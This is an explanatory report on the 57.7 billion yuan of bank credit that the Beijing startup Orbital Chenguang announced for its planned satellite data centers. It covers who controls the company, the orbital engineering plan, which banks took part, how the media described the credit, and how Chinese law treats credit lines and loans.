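# The 57.7 billion yuan in bank credit announced for Orbital Chenguang's space data centers

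## The company, its plan and the April 2026 announcement

Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光) is a Beijing startup, founded in December 2024, that plans to build data centers on satellites. On 20 April 2026 it announced a sale of shares to investors and 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) in credit lines from twelve Chinese banks. Most of the banks are state-linked, meaning that government bodies or state-owned companies control them or are their largest shareholders. A credit line lets a company borrow up to a set limit, and no account of the announcement describes a bank paying Orbital Chenguang any money.

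Some coverage described the credit lines more loosely. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called them "financing commitments" and then "funding". China in Space's headline, *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*, presented the money as already raised, although the article itself refers to "strategic credit lines". Jones (2026), in *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines*, the SpaceNews report that several other outlets drew on, kept to the narrower term, credit lines. TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* warned that such lines are not "immediately deployable capital".

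The most exact wording is in a June 2026 Chinese-language article in the Shanghai Securities News, *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*. It reports that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with the banks "or" obtained letters of intent from them. The article does not give the amount covered by each, so an unknown part of the total may rest on letters of intent, which are weaker.

### Credit lines, loans and equity

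Suppose a bank sets a ceiling of 5 billion yuan on its lending to a satellite company. No money changes hands yet. Two years later, the company applies for 200 million yuan to pay for a batch of satellites. The bank reviews the project, the company's accounts and any security it can offer, and may still refuse. If the bank agrees, they sign a loan contract, a binding agreement that fixes the amount, interest, maturity, purpose and security of that one loan. The company begins to owe money at drawdown, when it takes the 200 million yuan. The bank still has not committed to lend the other 4.8 billion yuan.

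A strategic credit agreement (战略授信协议) comes near the start of this sequence. It is a framework document in which the bank sets a credit ceiling and usually leaves each loan to later approval. In a letter of intent to lend (授信意向函), which comes earlier, the bank states that it is willing to consider lending. A bank can also use a credit line to promise to pay a supplier if its client fails to, so the client may use much of the line without receiving any cash.

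In an equity round, investors buy new shares, the company never has to repay the money, and the existing owners end up with a smaller share of the business. In the company's books, equity increases cash and owners' capital, a loan increases cash and debt by the same amount, and an unused credit line leaves cash and debt unchanged.

In April 2026, Orbital Chenguang announced a share sale and 57.7 billion yuan in bank credit. China in Space reported that the company had not disclosed how much the share sale raised. The figure reported around the world was therefore for the credit, which is further from cash in hand than money raised by selling shares.

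### Who controls Orbital Chenguang

The company grew out of the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology (北京星辰未来空间技术研究院). 上海证券报 describes the company as the first industrial project the institute incubated, and names the institute as its actual controller (实控人). In Chinese company law, an actual controller is whoever can direct a company in practice, through shares, agreements or other arrangements.

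The two organisations also share leaders. Zhang Shancong is chairman and chief scientist of the company and president of the institute. Zhang Zheyu is the company's chief executive and a vice-president of the institute, according to the Beijing News (新京报) article *算力上天、火箭成列、卫星出海，北京商业航天迈上新台阶* (2026).

Orbital Chenguang's shareholders include the listed company Shunho (顺灏股份), a Lenovo venture fund, a firm called 星空创新 (Xingkong Chuangxin) and several newcomers, one of them a Baidu fund, according to 金融界's *百度旗下基金等入股太空算力公司轨道辰光* (2026), a financial news item based on company registry data from June 2026. The institute is not listed under its own name, but it may well hold its shares through 星空创新, since its usual short name in Chinese is 星空院. The item does not identify that firm's owner.

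Shunho, a Shenzhen-listed company in the paper industry, does not control Orbital Chenguang, according to its filings. In April 2026, 顺灏股份's *关于放弃参股公司优先认缴出资权暨关联交易的进展公告* (2026) reported that Shunho's stake would fall from 27.8174% to 23.7756% because it had passed up its right to buy new shares. The change did not affect which companies Shunho consolidates in its accounts. A listed company has to consolidate any business it controls, and Shunho treats Orbital Chenguang as an outside holding. 顺灏股份's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), a notice dated 1 December, also described Shunho as only an investor in a startup that had not yet made a profit.

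The city of Beijing supports the institute, which had earlier received at least 140 million yuan ($20.5 million) in backing from the municipal government and the computer maker Lenovo, according to China in Space. Two city bodies, the science and technology commission and the Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park, presented the institute's plan at a conference on 27 November 2025, Tang (2025) reported in *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* for the business news service Yicai. Gong Weimi, a deputy director of the Zhongguancun body, said at the conference that the city would increase its support. A year later another deputy director, Guo Lantao, said that Beijing had made space data centers a priority of its innovation program for the 2026–2030 planning period, according to the Beijing News reporter 张 (2026) in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”*.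 City investment funds also bought shares in the company in May 2026.

The institute also leads a consortium, which began with 24 companies and research organisations. *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (北京青年报, Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) reported that they worked with Orbital Chenguang on its first test satellite, and that by late November 2026 the consortium had grown to 54 members in fields from satellite manufacture and launch to tracking and applications. The members divide up technical work, and no report describes them as borrowers or guarantors of the bank credit.

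Semafor, following SpaceNews, placed the deal within a Chinese strategy of putting state capital into private industry. That description fits the company's outward form, a limited company with venture investors and a listed shareholder, better than it fits the company's control. An institute backed by city money controls the company, whose main task is to carry out a plan that city bodies launched.

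How far this makes Orbital Chenguang a state company depends on the legal form of the institute, which the coverage leaves open. Tang calls it simply "a Beijing-based research institute". In China an organisation with that word in its name can be a public institution under a government body, a non-profit organisation, or an ordinary company:

- If the institute is a public institution, Orbital Chenguang is in substance a state-controlled company.
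- If it is a non-profit, the controller has no owners who could take out profits or whom a lender could ask for more capital.
- If it is a company, the answer lies one level up, with that company's own shareholders.

The distinction matters to a bank, but a signed guarantee would matter more. Shareholders in a Chinese limited company are normally liable for its debts only up to the capital they have subscribed, unless they sign a guarantee. Orbital Chenguang's registered capital, the nominal sum on record, was about 10.018 million yuan in June 2026. This figure shows how little its owners are bound to contribute on paper, but it is a poor guide to the company's cash because investors can pay far more than the nominal value for their shares. Nothing published about the April credit mentions a guarantee from the institute or the city.

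### The plan for data centers in orbit

An orbital data center is computing hardware on satellites, powered by sunlight and cooled by radiators that shed heat into space. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia, gives the usual case for building one, which is that AI will need terawatts of electricity, that grids on the ground will struggle to deliver that much, and that solar power in low orbit is nearly continuous. Chinese accounts add that data centers on the ground take up land and need cooling. The main argument against orbital data centers is cost. Zhang Zheyu conceded to 新京报 that computing in space still costs several times as much as on the ground, but expected the costs to converge within five to ten years as launches and satellites become cheaper.

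The plan puts the data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometers up. A satellite in this orbit passes close to both poles, circles the Earth about every 100 minutes, and stays roughly above the line between day and night, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. The orbit holds this position because the extra gravity of the bulge at the Earth's equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At this height, with the orbit tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or one full circle a year, which matches the Earth's motion round the Sun. Without this turning, the plane would keep facing the same way as the Earth moved, and the orbit would drift out of position within months.

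新京报 describes the sunlight as available "almost" 24 hours a day, which is more accurate than 上海证券报's description of it as uninterrupted. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 750 kilometers passes through the Earth's shadow around one of the two solstices, for up to about 18 minutes per orbit over a season of roughly eleven weeks. During those weeks, it needs batteries or has to run its computers at lower power. The season is longer at lower altitudes, which is one reason to prefer 700 to 800 kilometers to the roughly 500 at which the first test satellite flies.

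Cooling a data center in space is difficult because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, as Liu Yaoqi, head of the rival firm Zhongke Tiansuan, pointed out in Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*. Although the background temperature is close to −269°C, all the heat has to leave as radiation from a surface. 张 reports 500 watts per square meter for the radiator on the first test satellite. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would need two square kilometers of radiator.

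上海证券报 describes a planned system of computing satellites, relay links and ground control, with several data centers in orbit. Each data center would draw about one gigawatt and hold servers with about a million processor cards. China in Space reports that the finished constellation will have sixteen spacecraft connected by laser links. Zhang Shancong set out three construction phases at the November 2025 conference.

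| Phase | Work | Stated targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Solve power supply and cooling, fly test satellites, build a first constellation | 200 kilowatts of power and 1,000 POPS of computing; process data that satellites collect |
| 2028–2030 | Learn to assemble structures in orbit, cut costs, build a second constellation | 400,000 PFlops by 2030, in Tang's account; process data sent up from the ground |
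| 2031–2035 | Mass-produce satellites, launch them and dock them together in orbit | A large data center that could make space a main site of computing |

The targets are less firm than the table suggests. POPS and PFlops both count quadrillions of operations per second. But a "Flop" is a calculation with decimal numbers, while makers often quote "OPS" for much simpler arithmetic on small whole numbers. 北京青年报 gives the first satellite's capacity for 4-bit integers, about the simplest kind in use. For the first phase, 上海证券报 gives 1,000 POPS and Tang gives 1,000 PFlops. A constellation could reach 1,000 POPS with far less hardware than it would need for 1,000 PFlops.

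The accounts of the later phases do not agree either. Tang equates the 2030 target with the present capacity of all data centers on the ground in China, while Xinhua says the project will pass that level by 2035. Xinhua also calls the final system "megawatt-scale" a few paragraphs after giving its power as more than one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The gigawatt figure matches the other reports and is probably correct. Even so, the published figures are imprecise, so any estimate of how much borrowing the plan could justify would be rough.

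Orbital Chenguang is still early in the first phase of its plan. Its first test satellite, Chenguang-1, was due around the start of 2026 and reached orbit on 24 July 2026. The satellite's maximum power is 6 kilowatts, so the 200 kilowatts planned for 2027 would take about 33 satellites of its size. A single one-gigawatt data center would need 5,000 times as much power as the 2027 target. For 2027 the institute has announced a second generation of test satellites and a move towards what Zhang Shancong called small-scale demonstration, which sounds more modest than the original target. Orbital Chenguang had nothing in orbit when it announced its bank credit in April 2026, and two months later 上海证券报 still described it as being at the engineering validation stage.

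## Which banks were named and what the reports say they promised

China in Space dates the announcement to 20 April 2026. 上海证券报 (the Shanghai Securities News) puts it at the end of April, which is too late, because Semafor and Jones had both covered it by 22 April. Chinese outlets call the accompanying share sale the company's Pre-A1 round.

Public information about the credit comes from the company, through journalists' reports. China in Space based its report on a company statement and translated a remark in it by Chen Liguang of Haisong Capital, an investment firm that was buying shares. Chen praised the prospects of computing in orbit and promised Haisong's help with testing and commercial deployment. China in Space does not report a similar remark from any bank.

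The accounts agree on the total, 57.7 billion yuan, and nearly agree on the number of banks. China in Space names twelve, and TechRepublic gives "a dozen". The venture capital news site 投中网 (ChinaVenture), in *轨道辰光近日完成新一轮融资* (2026), gives "more than ten" (十余家). 上海证券报 names six and indicates there were others. Those six are the first six on China in Space's list, in the same order, so both outlets probably used the same list from the company.

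### The twelve banks and their owners

Chambers' *Debt Finance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says commercial banks, including the large state-owned ones, dominate China's loan market. Three of the twelve named banks are large state-owned banks: Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications. Seven are joint-stock banks, which operate nationally and have a wider mix of shareholders. Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou are city commercial banks, which began as lenders to a single city.

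The coverage of the announcement does not describe who owns the banks. Their main shareholders have changed little in recent years, although the exact stakes change. In 2025, for example, the Ministry of Finance put new capital into Bank of China and Bank of Communications. The table shows the general pattern of ownership in recent years rather than each bank's exact shareholdings on the day of the announcement.

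| Bank | Leading shareholders | Type of owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | Central Huijin, the central government's holding company for financial firms | Central government |
| Agricultural Bank of China | Central Huijin and the Ministry of Finance | Central government |
| Bank of Communications | Ministry of Finance, followed by the British bank HSBC | Central government |
| CITIC Bank | CITIC Group, a central state conglomerate | Central state group |
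| China Everbright Bank | China Everbright Group, which Central Huijin controls | Central state group |
| China Merchants Bank | China Merchants Group, a central state-owned company | Central state group |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank | Shanghai International Group, which belongs to the city of Shanghai, followed by a unit of China Mobile | Local government |
| Industrial Bank | Financial bodies of Fujian province | Local government |
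| Huaxia Bank | Shougang, a steel group that belongs to the city of Beijing, followed by a unit of State Grid | Local government |
| Bank of Beijing | The Dutch bank ING, followed by two companies that belong to the city of Beijing | Local government |
| Bank of Hangzhou | Companies that belong to the city of Hangzhou | Local government |
| China Minsheng Bank | Dajia Life Insurance, followed by private companies | Mainly private |

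"State-linked" clearly fits ten of the twelve banks, though the strength of the link varies. The central government is the majority owner of Agricultural Bank of China and can appoint its leadership. China Merchants Group and its affiliates hold a little under 30 percent of China Merchants Bank, which has long reported that it has no controlling shareholder.

Bank of Beijing is a less obvious case because its largest shareholder, ING, is foreign. ING has held about 13 percent in recent years. The two city-owned companies below it have held about 17 percent between them, and the bank has close ties to the city, so the label still seems fair.

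Minsheng is the hardest bank to classify. Private companies founded it in 1996 as China's first national bank with mainly private owners, and firms such as the agricultural group New Hope have remained among its important shareholders. No shareholder controls it. Its largest shareholder, Dajia, is an insurer that took over the assets of Anbang, a private insurance group that the government seized in 2018. Dajia's main owner at the start was a state-run rescue fund. Minsheng could therefore be called state-linked because of this one shareholder, but not state-owned. Semafor's phrase, "state-owned or -linked banks", suits the group as a whole but fits Minsheng only loosely.

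The label also makes the lenders sound more united than they are. The owners behind the eleven other banks are the central government, three central state groups, the province of Fujian and the cities of Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou. These owners have different interests, and nothing in the coverage shows that any of them told its bank to support the company. Bank credit also differs from state capital because banks lend mostly from deposits.

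The city of Beijing supports the institute that controls Orbital Chenguang, and its companies are leading shareholders in Huaxia Bank and Bank of Beijing. Those ties could have made introductions easier, but they would not explain the other ten banks, some of which answer to governments hundreds of kilometers away.

Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the country's biggest bank, is not on the list. Neither is China Construction Bank or China Development Bank, the policy bank that finances much of the country's long-term infrastructure. Their absence need not mean that they doubted the technology. In September 2026, ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China signed strategic credit agreements with two other companies that plan computing satellites, as 胡 (2026) reported in *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天* for the business news service Yicai.

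### How the reports described the promise

The English-language reports differ mainly in how firm they make the banks' promise sound. Jones opened with "early-stage funding and extensive credit backing", which distinguishes the money raised by selling shares from the banks' credit. TechRepublic, which drew on Jones's report, made the same distinction in its opening lines.

Semafor's phrase "financing commitments" is stronger. In international lending, a bank that gives a commitment normally has to lend if the borrower meets agreed conditions, and the borrower often pays a fee for the promise. No report mentions such conditions or a fee in this case. But business journalists also use the word loosely. Caixin's *State Automaker Arranges 1 Trillion Yuan of Credit Lines* (2018) called the state carmaker FAW's 1.02 trillion yuan of credit lines "credit commitments", while pointing out that such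 agreements do not necessarily lead to borrowing. Semafor may have used the word in the same loose sense, but its short item did not include that caveat.

Other reports first used the correct term but later described the credit lines as an investment, although a bank has invested nothing if the client has not used the credit. TechRepublic warned that the lines were not immediately deployable, but near the end referred to "China's investment". *China's $8.4B Orbital Data Center Push Sets Up Space-Based AI Showdown*, on carboncredits.com, went from "credit lines" in one sentence to "funding" and "one of the largest known investments" in the next.

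Translation may explain some of the confusion between credit and money already received. The Chinese word 融资 covers raising money in general, including arranging credit that a company has not yet used, while "financed" in English suggests that the money has arrived. 上海证券报 introduces the banks' support as major progress in "debt financing" (债权融资), and a translator who stopped at that phrase could easily think a loan had been completed.

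The rest of the same sentence, which refers to signed agreements "or" letters of intent, is much more precise. 投中网 gave almost the same account on 26 June. China in Space, Semafor and TechRepublic do not mention letters of intent.

The two Chinese outlets probably did not report independently. Both published just after the company announced another share sale, and both call it "a hard-technology company still at the stage of engineering validation" (仍处于工程验证阶段的硬科技公司). They most likely used text the company supplied. If so, the mention of letters is more believable, because a company that wants to impress investors has little reason to invent a weaker form of support. The April statement may have mentioned the letters too, and the English-language writers may have dropped them when shortening it.

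Because the Chinese reports say the banks signed agreements "or" (或) sent letters, it is unclear how much of the total each covers. The wording would be equally true if ten banks had signed agreements worth 50 billion yuan and two had sent letters covering the other 7.7 billion, or if two had signed agreements worth 7.7 billion and ten had sent letters covering the other 50 billion. The reports therefore don't support the claim that twelve banks signed agreements for 57.7 billion yuan.

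The financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) republished the 上海证券报 article under a summary line that described the company as having received more than 57.7 billion yuan in bank credit. The summary leaves out the letters and turns an exact total into a minimum. Someone who read only the summary would think the sum was larger and firmer than the article supports.

The June articles suggest that little changed in the two months after the April announcement. They appeared during publicity for the company's fundraising, when it had good reason to mention any progress with the banks, but neither outlet reports that a letter had become an agreement or that an agreement had led to a loan. This is weak evidence, since each article covers the April announcement in a single sentence.

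### The terms that nobody published

Orbital Chenguang is not a listed company, so it had no general duty to publish the terms of its credit. Several other Chinese companies have disclosed more. The published accounts of the April announcement leave out the following:

- **Each bank's amount.** In the September deal, 胡 reported 5 billion yuan from each of the two banks, with a first tranche of 500 million each for the satellites and supporting facilities. Orbital Chenguang gave one total for all its banks and no first tranche.
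- **The split between agreements and letters.** A company can report such a split without giving away much. Xingyun Technology (行云科技) had applied for 21.544 billion yuan of credit by 28 October 2026 and had signed financing and credit contracts for 6.689 billion, according to 金融界's *行云科技截至10月28日已申请授信215.44亿元，已签融资及授信合同66.89亿元* (2026), a short AI-written item on remarks the company made to investors. Its signed contracts came to 31 percent of what it had applied for.
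- **The kind of credit.** The data center company Range Intelligent (润泽科技) planned to apply for up to 50 billion yuan in new credit, which could take the form of loans, guarantees, letters of credit, bills or leases, as 中国基金报's *A股罕见，300442，拟新增不超过500亿元授信额度* (2026) reported. No one has published a similar list for Orbital Chenguang, so some of its total may be for guarantees.
- **The purpose.** The banks may have had satellites, launches, ground stations or day-to-day expenses in mind. A bank that would pay for computers on the ground might not pay for hardware that a failed launch could destroy.
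- **Interest and fees.** Without a rate, nobody can work out whether the banks were offering cheap money as a favor to a priority industry or charging for the risk of an untested technology.
- **Maturity.** The company's plan runs to 2035. A loan due within a year could cover a supplier's bill, but it would be a poor way to pay for satellites that take several years to earn their cost back.
- **Security and guarantors.** A lender to an ordinary data center can take a claim on land, buildings and equipment, and sell them if the borrower defaults. It would have far more trouble recovering and selling a satellite. The reports name no guarantor either.
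- **Conditions.** Banks could require a successful test flight, signed customers or a minimum amount of shareholders' money before they lend. Orbital Chenguang had no satellite in orbit in April, so any condition of this sort would have put borrowing some way off.
- **Expiry.** If the lines last for one year, a common period in China, they will run out in April 2027 unless the banks renew them. That is before the end of the first phase of the company's plan.
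- **Who approved the credit.** A bank's head office and its Beijing branch may have different limits on what they can approve. The reports give only the names of the banks.

Orbital Chenguang appears to have gone further than the two listed companies had when they made their disclosures, since its banks had already responded in some form. The chip company 炬芯科技's *关于向银行申请综合授信额度的公告* (2026) concerns its own board's permission to apply for up to 1 billion yuan in credit over twelve months, and leaves the type, amount and duration to the banks' final approval. Range Intelligent also still had to negotiate with lenders, and told investors that signed agreements would set the final amounts.

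Even so, both notices include a caution that is mostly missing from the coverage of Orbital Chenguang. 炬芯科技 stated that the credit ceiling was not the amount it would raise. Fewer headlines might have presented the 57.7 billion yuan as money raised if Orbital Chenguang's announcement had included a similar line.

### The average of 4.8 billion yuan per bank

The total averages about 4.8 billion yuan for each of the twelve banks. This is a reasonable size for a strategic credit agreement in this industry and close to the 5 billion that each bank offered in the September deal, but it is a poor estimate of what any particular bank offered.

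The twelve banks are unlikely to have promised equal shares. Each share would be about 4.808 billion yuan, and banks tend to set credit ceilings in round numbers. The banks also differ greatly in size. Agricultural Bank of China has roughly twenty times the assets of Bank of Hangzhou, so a risk that is trivial for the larger bank could be serious for the smaller one.

Very different splits among the twelve banks would produce the same average. For example, two banks might have offered 20 billion yuan each, and the other ten 1.77 billion on average. The company would then depend heavily on two lenders for credit, and losing either would remove more than a third of the total. If the lines were of similar size, losing one would remove only about a twelfth.

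The average also gives signed agreements and letters of intent equal weight. A bank that was only willing to consider a loan could put a large amount in a letter at little risk, so the largest amounts in the total may be among the least certain, although nothing published shows whether they are.

According to 金融界, the company's registered capital was about 9.54 million yuan before the June share sale raised it slightly. The average credit line of 4.8 billion yuan is about 500 times that, although registered capital understates what investors had put in. The undisclosed conditions matter because a young company with no profits would normally need strong security, a guarantor or much more shareholders' money before a bank let it borrow that much.

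### Whether any bank confirmed the deal

China in Space, Semafor, TechRepublic, 投中网 and 上海证券报 do not quote a banker or cite a statement from any of the twelve banks, so the claim relies on the company's word.

The banks' silence is not very suspicious. All twelve are listed and must announce events that matter to their investors, but a credit line of a few billion yuan is small for a bank with trillions in assets. Banks also generally keep their clients' business confidential. 胡 covered the September deal from the trade fair in Hangzhou where the two companies launched their project. That report also quoted nobody from the banks, though it quoted people from the satellite and rocket companies.

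The banks probably did offer something. Orbital Chenguang named large, well-known institutions, any of which could have contradicted it in public, and none of these reports mentions a denial. Two months later, Chinese outlets repeated the total and some of the names. An offer would also fit what other lenders were doing. In July, Caixin's *Chinese Lenders Chase Commercial-Space Boom* (2026) reported that commercial banks were increasing their credit support for the space industry after a rocket had put 20 satellites of the Qianfan internet constellation into orbit.

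A bank's confirmation would be more useful if it named the document involved than if it only repeated the total or expressed general support for commercial space. If Bank of Hangzhou said it had signed an agreement with a ceiling of 2 billion yuan, for instance, that would establish one part of the total and show that at least one bank had done more than issue a letter.

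## What a credit line obliges a Chinese bank to do

A Chinese bank that signs a strategic credit agreement usually takes on little legal duty to lend. That duty begins with a loan contract, and even then, standard contracts give the bank several ways to stop lending. Whether a bank gave Orbital Chenguang a strategic agreement or only a letter of intent, the company could not normally use it to demand money.

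The table lists the stages of a loan from the first letter to repayment. A bank may also approve a credit ceiling internally before it signs a strategic agreement.

| Step | Who can still withdraw | What a court would probably enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Bank and company | No duty to lend; at most, compensation for negotiating in bad faith |
| Strategic credit agreement | Usually both | A duty to sign a loan contract, but only if the text contains a definite promise to do so |
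| Internal credit approval | The bank | Nothing |
| Loan contract | The bank, on grounds listed in the contract | Compensation if the bank refuses to lend without such grounds |
| Drawdown | Neither, for money already paid out | Repayment with interest |
| Monitoring | The bank, for money not yet paid out | Early repayment if the company breaks the contract |

### Letters of intent and strategic agreements

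Chinese law recognizes preliminary contracts (预约合同), which are binding promises to sign a later contract. The Supreme People's Court set out a test for them in an interpretation of the Civil Code that took effect on 5 December 2023. According to *最高法出台民法典合同编通则司法解释* (2023), a notice from the trade-law service 贸法通, the two sides must have agreed to conclude the later contract within a certain period, or one of them must have paid a deposit to secure it. It must also be clear who the parties are and what the contract will cover. A letter of intent or memorandum that only expresses a wish to do business does not qualify. A letter in which a bank says it is willing to consider a loan would almost certainly fail this test.

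Under Article 500 of the Civil Code, a bank could still owe compensation if it negotiated in bad faith. Orbital Chenguang would have to show more than a refusal after an honest review, for example that the bank only pretended to consider lending or hid an important fact.

Courts look at what the parties agreed, not the document's title. In *场外公司债券交易之预约及其违约责任*, 葛 (2023), a judge at the Shanghai Financial Court, discussed a dispute that began with a WeChat conversation in June 2019. A buyer and an employee of an insurance asset manager agreed on the sale of 100,000 corporate bonds at 65 yuan each, or 6.5 million yuan. The conversation could not complete the sale, because these bonds must be traded through the stock exchange's own procedure. But 葛 concluded that such an understanding can be a preliminary contract if it fixes the parties, the number of bonds and the amount, and that a party who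 breaks it can owe compensation.

A strategic credit agreement also names two parties and an amount, but the amount is only a maximum. If a bank offers up to 5 billion yuan but reserves the right to approve each loan, the client has no specific loan to claim. The client would have a much stronger claim if the bank had promised to sign, by the end of September, a five-year loan of 500 million yuan for a named group of satellites.

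Even a successful claim would be worth far less than the credit line. 冉 and 李 (2025), legal scholars at Wuhan University, argue that compensation for breaking a preliminary contract should fall between what the other party lost by relying on it and what that party would have gained from the final contract. They would allow the higher amount only in particular circumstances. For a borrower, the lower amount might be its legal and audit fees. The higher amount would be closer to the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere than to the loan itself, which the company would have had to repay. If a replacement loan of 200 million yuan cost one percentage point more, the loss would be 2 million yuan a year.

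Lawyers disagree about whether a court can order the reluctant party to enter into the final contract. 冉 and 李 think courts should be able to in some cases, although the 2023 interpretation could be read as ruling this out.

### Approval inside the bank

The staff who negotiate an agreement do not decide on the loan. The National Financial Regulatory Administration's *固定资产贷款管理办法* (2024), which covers loans for fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, requires banks to separate lending from review and let the reviewers decide independently. Before the reviewers decide, other staff must investigate the borrower's ownership, accounts and debts, the project's feasibility and permits, and the source of repayment. They report their findings in writing, and the bank then prepares a separate risk assessment.

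A credit approval is an internal bank decision, so a client cannot sue on it. It may carry conditions that last beyond the first payment. China Merchants Bank, one of the twelve banks, described software for checking such conditions in *基于大模型技术的智能信贷服务* (2025). The software breaks past credit approvals into separate items and helps staff follow up on those that still need checking after the bank has lent.

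Some banks sign a further contract at this stage. CITIC Bank's *人民币流动资金贷款合同* (2024), a standard contract for working-capital loans, has an optional clause that places the loan under a comprehensive credit contract (综合授信合同). Each loan then uses up part of that contract's limit. A comprehensive credit contract is more formal than a strategic framework, but it may still let the bank decide whether to lend. Under Bank of China's *个人循环贷款额度协议（适用于“E抵贷”产品）* (2025), an agreement for individuals, the customer can use the credit line only after meeting any other conditions the bank thinks necessary. Corporate agreements may differ, but this example shows that a signed agreement with a fixed limit need not give the customer a right to the money.

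### The loan contract and drawdown

A loan contract gives the borrower a stronger position, because under Article 671 of the Civil Code a lender that fails to provide the agreed sum on the agreed date must compensate the borrower for its losses. For a fixed-asset loan, the contract must also set out the conditions for drawdown and how the bank will pay out the money.

CITIC, another of the twelve banks, has considerable freedom under its standard contract to decide whether to lend. Before each drawdown, the borrower must show that its credit and finances have not worsened in a way that threatens repayment, and meet any other conditions CITIC sets. The bank can review the unused amount at least once every twelve months and reduce it. It can also stop lending because of changes in the economy, the market or the borrower's credit, without breaking the contract. The borrower cannot withdraw a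 drawdown request, but if it defaults, CITIC can refuse to pay out even after receiving the request.

The same contract also defines default broadly. It includes financial losses that CITIC believes may harm its rights, and a downturn in the borrower's industry that seriously threatens repayment. Orbital Chenguang had still not made a profit in December 2026, so this wording could give CITIC grounds to stop lending almost from the start.

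A company that borrows billions would negotiate its own terms and might get such clauses removed. It could also challenge them in court, because Article 497 of the Civil Code voids a standard term that unreasonably frees the party that wrote it from liability. But a satellite company that needed the money for a launch might miss the launch long before the court ruled.

Under the fixed-asset measures, when a company draws on a loan to pay a supplier more than 10 million yuan in a single payment, the bank must check the documents and send the money through the company's account to the supplier, normally within five working days. This would apply to most bills for satellites and launches. A drawdown would therefore leave a loan receipt, a supply contract and a matching payment, although none would normally be public.

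The bank then has to monitor the company and the project. It can demand early repayment if the company misuses the money. If construction falls behind spending, the bank has to agree on new conditions with the company or use its rights under the contract to stop further payments. CITIC's contract also requires the borrower to give thirty working days' notice, and obtain written consent, for share transfers, large fundraisings and changes in registered capital that could affect its ability to repay. Orbital Chenguang sold new shares in both April and June 2026, so it might have needed consent from any lender with this clause.

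### Which loans the company could take

The main lending rules date from 2024. China Daily's *Revised rules to improve loan climate* (2024) reported that new measures on fixed-asset, working-capital and personal loans would take effect on 1 July that year.

A working-capital loan covers day-to-day costs. Under the working-capital measures, it should normally last no more than three years, or five if the business takes a long time to collect its revenue. The measures also bar the borrower from spending it on fixed assets, so Orbital Chenguang could use such a loan for wages or rent, but not for satellites it planned to keep and operate.

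Banks also have to limit a working-capital loan to what the company really needs. The regulator's usual formula, which it published with the earlier rules in 2010, starts from sales:

Working capital needed = last year's sales × (1 − profit margin) × (1 + expected sales growth) ÷ number of times working capital turns over in a year

For a company with sales of 100 million yuan, a 10 percent margin, expected growth of 20 percent and two turnovers a year, the formula gives 54 million yuan. From this the bank subtracts the company's own funds and existing loans. For a company with no sales, the formula gives zero, whatever its prospects. *“三个办法”解读（上）* (郑, 鄢, 应 and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists changes to this calculation among the main revisions, so banks may now have more room to adapt it. Banks still cannot lend more than the borrower needs.

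Orbital Chenguang would need a fixed-asset loan to pay for satellites. These loans can normally last up to ten years, and longer ones need approval from the bank's head office or from staff it has authorized. If the loan runs for more than a year, the company has to repay the principal in instalments, normally at least twice a year. If repayment depends mainly on income from the project, the first instalment is due within a year of the project being ready for use. In that case, Orbital Chenguang would need paying customers soon after its satellites were working.

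A large loan for a data center in orbit would probably count as project finance, meaning a fixed-asset loan to a company that mainly builds or runs one project and has little other income to repay it. The regulator used to cover such loans in separate 2009 guidelines, but 郑 and colleagues' *“三个办法”解读（下）* (2024) explains that the new fixed-asset measures replaced those guidelines and kept most of their content.

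**Shareholder capital.** Before each drawdown, the bank has to confirm that shareholders have paid in their share of the project's cost in proportion to the loan. The regulator can punish a bank that lends before this money arrives. The required percentage comes from a State Council schedule issued in 2015 and amended in 2019, not from the fixed-asset measures, and is 20 percent for most industries. The schedule has no separate category for satellites, so the general rate would most likely apply.

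If shareholders had to provide 20 percent of a project's cost, a loan of 200 million yuan would require 50 million yuan from them. If Orbital Chenguang used all 57.7 billion yuan of credit for such projects, it would need about 14.4 billion yuan of its own capital, and the projects would cost about 72.1 billion yuan. The company would have to raise far more from investors before it could use most of the credit.

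Under the Commercial Bank Law and the 2018 rules on large exposures, a bank may lend a single company no more than 10 percent of its capital. A loan of 4.8 billion yuan would exceed this limit only if the bank had less than 48 billion yuan in capital, and all twelve banks have much more. The limit would matter if a few banks had promised most of the total. A loan of 20 billion yuan would require at least 200 billion yuan in capital, which Bank of Hangzhou may not have.

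Banks that finance the same project should in principle make one syndicated loan, lending together on shared terms, to avoid financing the same costs twice. *新规落地* (郑 and colleagues, 2024) describes the current rules on syndicated loans, which took effect on 1 November 2024. If the twelve credit lines were all meant for the same satellites, adding up their ceilings could overstate what the banks would lend.

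Trial rules from 2018 also require banks to manage a company's credit jointly once three or more of them have lent it at least 5 billion yuan in total. The banks then set one ceiling for all its borrowing. Orbital Chenguang would reach this threshold after drawing less than 9 percent of the announced total. Unused credit does not count towards the threshold, so the twelve banks could each have offered a large line without first agreeing on how much debt the company could bear.

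### What could replace profits and ordinary collateral

Banks find young technology companies hard to lend to partly because a lender gains little if the company succeeds. Suppose a bank lends 100 million yuan for a year. It earns 2 million yuan above its funding costs if the company repays, and loses 80 million if the company fails. The bank loses money overall if more than about one in forty such loans fail. An investor who buys shares can accept a much higher failure rate, because one success may be worth many times the original investment.

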